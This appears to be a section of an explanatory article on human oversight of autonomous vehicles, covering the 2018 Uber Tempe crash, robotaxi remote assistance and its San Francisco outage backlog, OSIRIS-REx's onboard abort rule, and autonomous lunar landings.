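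The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that this simple check might have saved her.

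### Why the operator did not intervene

The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked only afterwards.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. The lower figure looks slightly cautious. When the car came out of a curve and the woman was in plain view, it was about 74 m from her and travelling at 20 m/s. It needed 22 m to stop with full braking, which left the operator 52 m, or 2.6 seconds, to react. That is just enough time for an urgent takeover, which takes 2.25 seconds on average. A slower operator could still have reduced the impact speed or given the woman time to get clear.

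The alert could not have helped even an attentive operator. It came two seconds too late for someone with an average reaction time, and an alert at the start of the suppression would also have come too late. Uber's design could work only if the operator noticed the danger before the software detected it.

People are bad at this kind of watching. The NTSB cites research on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable machine less carefully, which makes people more likely to miss a failure. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the final trip, she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds continuously.

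The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that raised an alarm when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and phased out action suppression.

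### Questions instead of steering

Most companies that run driverless cars don't rely on remote staff to prevent collisions. The staff answer questions that a car sends when its software can't determine how to proceed, such as whether a road is closed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents don't continuously watch the cars and that the driving software can reject their advice.

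In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A US team handles collisions and other incidents. Only this team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

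Seven companies answered questions about their remote staff for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, but none would disclose how often the staff intervene. Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on the average time its agents can spend on each ride. Seventy agents working without a break provide 11,760 hours a week for over 400,000 rides, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride. The real average must be lower because some agents will be waiting for a question.

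The companies were more willing to disclose signal delays:

| Company | One-way delay | Distance covered at 15 m/s while a signal goes both ways |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 0.10–0.14 s; 0.5 s at worst | 3–4 m; 15 m at worst |
| Waymo, US staff | 0.15 s | 4.5 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 0.25 s | 7.5 m |
| Motional | 0.3 s to the staff, 0.08 s back | 5.7 m |
| Nuro | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| Zoox | 0.33 s at worst | 10 m at worst |
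| Aurora, Tesla | not disclosed | |

Markey's office considers these differences a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. For staff who only answer questions, that threshold matters less than how long they take to read and answer each one, since the car can wait. Markey asked how long a human takes to start handling a request, but his report gives only signal delays.

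Tesla is an exception, because its staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. The low speed makes this much easier to justify, since a car at 10 mph (4.5 m/s) needs about 15 m to respond and stop instead of 60 m, given the 0.3-second signal delay and average takeover time used earlier. Tesla didn't disclose its signal delay, so nobody outside the company can check whether 0.3 seconds is a fair assumption.

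Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its staff cannot drive them remotely. If nobody answers a lorry's request for help, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A late answer should then delay the lorry without endangering anyone, if it can find a safe place to wait.

All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this hasn't always worked. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from an agent. A gate can check a suggested path for collisions, but checking an agent's answer to a question the car couldn't resolve itself is much harder. If an agent wrongly tells the car that a stop sign doesn't apply, the path past the bus may still pass the collision check.

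### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

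The queue for human help grows whenever questions arrive faster than people can answer them. In a hypothetical example, 70 agents who each need 30 seconds per question can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask a question every five minutes, 200 questions arrive each minute and the queue grows by 60. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait more than four minutes, even though the signal delay is still a fraction of a second.

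Staffing based on ordinary days would be inadequate for this danger because it is sufficient only when the cars need help at different times. A power cut gives them all the same problem at once, much as one featureless patch of ground made Perseverance's position measurements fail together. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this power cut also disrupted mobile networks. More agents might therefore not have been enough.

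The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that at least three of the stopped cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. At a city hearing, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers to emergency crews who called its hotline.

Some cars also blocked one another. Smith notes that some may have to be moved before others, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately. An agent could correctly tell one car to go ahead while another stopped car is in its way.

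Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software fault in the cars. That fairly describes the staffing problem, but the cars' design also contributed, because they needed human confirmation at some junctions and thousands of junctions could change at once. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

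### Carrying a human veto on board

If no answer can arrive in time, people can decide in advance what the vehicle should refuse to do and equip it to apply that decision. NASA did this for the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft, which collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu on 20 October 2020. A signal took about 18.5 minutes each way, so a question and its answer would have taken about 37 minutes. In that time the spacecraft, approaching the surface at about 10 cm per second, would have travelled about 220 m.

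The team had expected smoother ground, but Bennu was covered in boulders. The chosen site, Nightingale, had a safe area only about 16 m across. The team used pictures from orbit to make a hazard map of the site, marking where contact could damage the spacecraft.

During the descent, the spacecraft compared its camera images with stored pictures of landmarks to work out its position and predict where it would touch the surface. If the predicted point was in a hazardous part of the map when the spacecraft reached a height of 5 m, it would fire its thrusters and back away. At 10 cm per second, it was then about 50 seconds from the surface, which gave the computer enough time to act but was far too short for anyone on Earth to intervene.

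The prediction passed the check, and OSIRIS-REx touched the surface within a metre of its target. In September 2023 it delivered 121.6 g of Bennu to Earth. The team could use a strict rule because a needless refusal would have done little harm. Backing away was safe, and the spacecraft carried enough nitrogen, the gas it used to stir up the sample, for three attempts.

The map didn't cover every danger. The surface was so loose that the sampling arm sank about half a metre into it, and the spacecraft would have kept sinking if it hadn't fired its thrusters. The spacecraft was safe because the team had programmed it to leave after a few seconds, whatever the ground was like.

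### Choosing a landing site on the Moon

A signal takes only 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, but a lander can't wait while somebody on Earth studies the ground. A lander descending at 10 m/s falls 53 m during the signal delay plus the average time a person needs to take over. Some landers therefore choose the exact landing spot themselves, within an area people selected.

Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost did this on 2 March 2025. It found its position by comparing the ground with stored maps, and moved away from hazards twice during the descent. It landed upright on the plain of Mare Crisium, within 100 m of its target.

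Four days later Athena, built by Intuitive Machines, landed near the Moon's south pole. It was also designed to choose a safe landing spot using its onboard systems, but it ended up on its side in a crater about 250 m from its target, and the mission ended within a day. The company blamed noisy readings from the laser altimeter, which measures height, along with long shadows and craters that looked different from how they did in pictures taken from orbit. A lander that misjudges its height or position can't reliably avoid hazards, even if people have carefully defined what counts as one.

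The two landings show how much the delegated choice depends on measurements that nobody can correct during the descent. We can't conclude from them that one company's method is better, because Athena's landing was also a harder test, with the Sun always low near the pole.

### Which human roles remain

People have the most time when they set limits before the vehicle moves. They can spend months on a hazard map or a tilt limit, but they have to foresee what the vehicle will meet. Approving a particular plan, as rover teams do before sending a drive, lets them use newer information, though not anything the vehicle detects on the way.

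A person can answer a vehicle's questions while it is under way, but only if the vehicle can detect that it needs help, it can wait safely, and somebody is free to answer. Uber's software didn't identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before the crash. The Cruise car in San Francisco began its second movement 0.05 seconds after stopping, too soon for a remote agent to forbid it.

Reviewing a movement afterwards has no such deadline, so it is the one role a person can fill however long the delay is. A review can reveal a bad limit or a careless supervisor before the next crash. Aurora says it records every remote assistance session, links it to the person who handled it, and analyses any session that was active during a crash. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recordings it could have reviewed in a similar way, but it seldom looked at them.

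### What the rules require

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance in March 2026, according to Markey's office. Each company therefore decided for itself how much delay was acceptable and what its staff had to know. Waymo's agents in the Philippines, for example, need a local driving licence but not an American one.

On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was working on a law to regulate where remote staff are based, what qualifications they need, how long the signal delay can be and what companies must report. A limit on signal delay would be easy to enforce, but it wouldn't have prevented the backlog in San Francisco. To do that, a rule would have to limit how long a car waits for an answer when many others are also requesting help, and require the car to wait somewhere safe if nobody responds.

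Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving, in force since 1 March 2025, requires an operator in Switzerland to monitor driverless vehicles in real time, according to the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility. Waymo's current system wouldn't meet this requirement because its agents respond to questions but don't watch the cars continuously.

Real-time monitoring could help an operator notice a car that is stranded or has failed to ask for help. It is much weaker protection against a sudden collision, because the operator would need the same four seconds as the supervisor in the first example and would have to be looking at the right screen when the hazard appeared.
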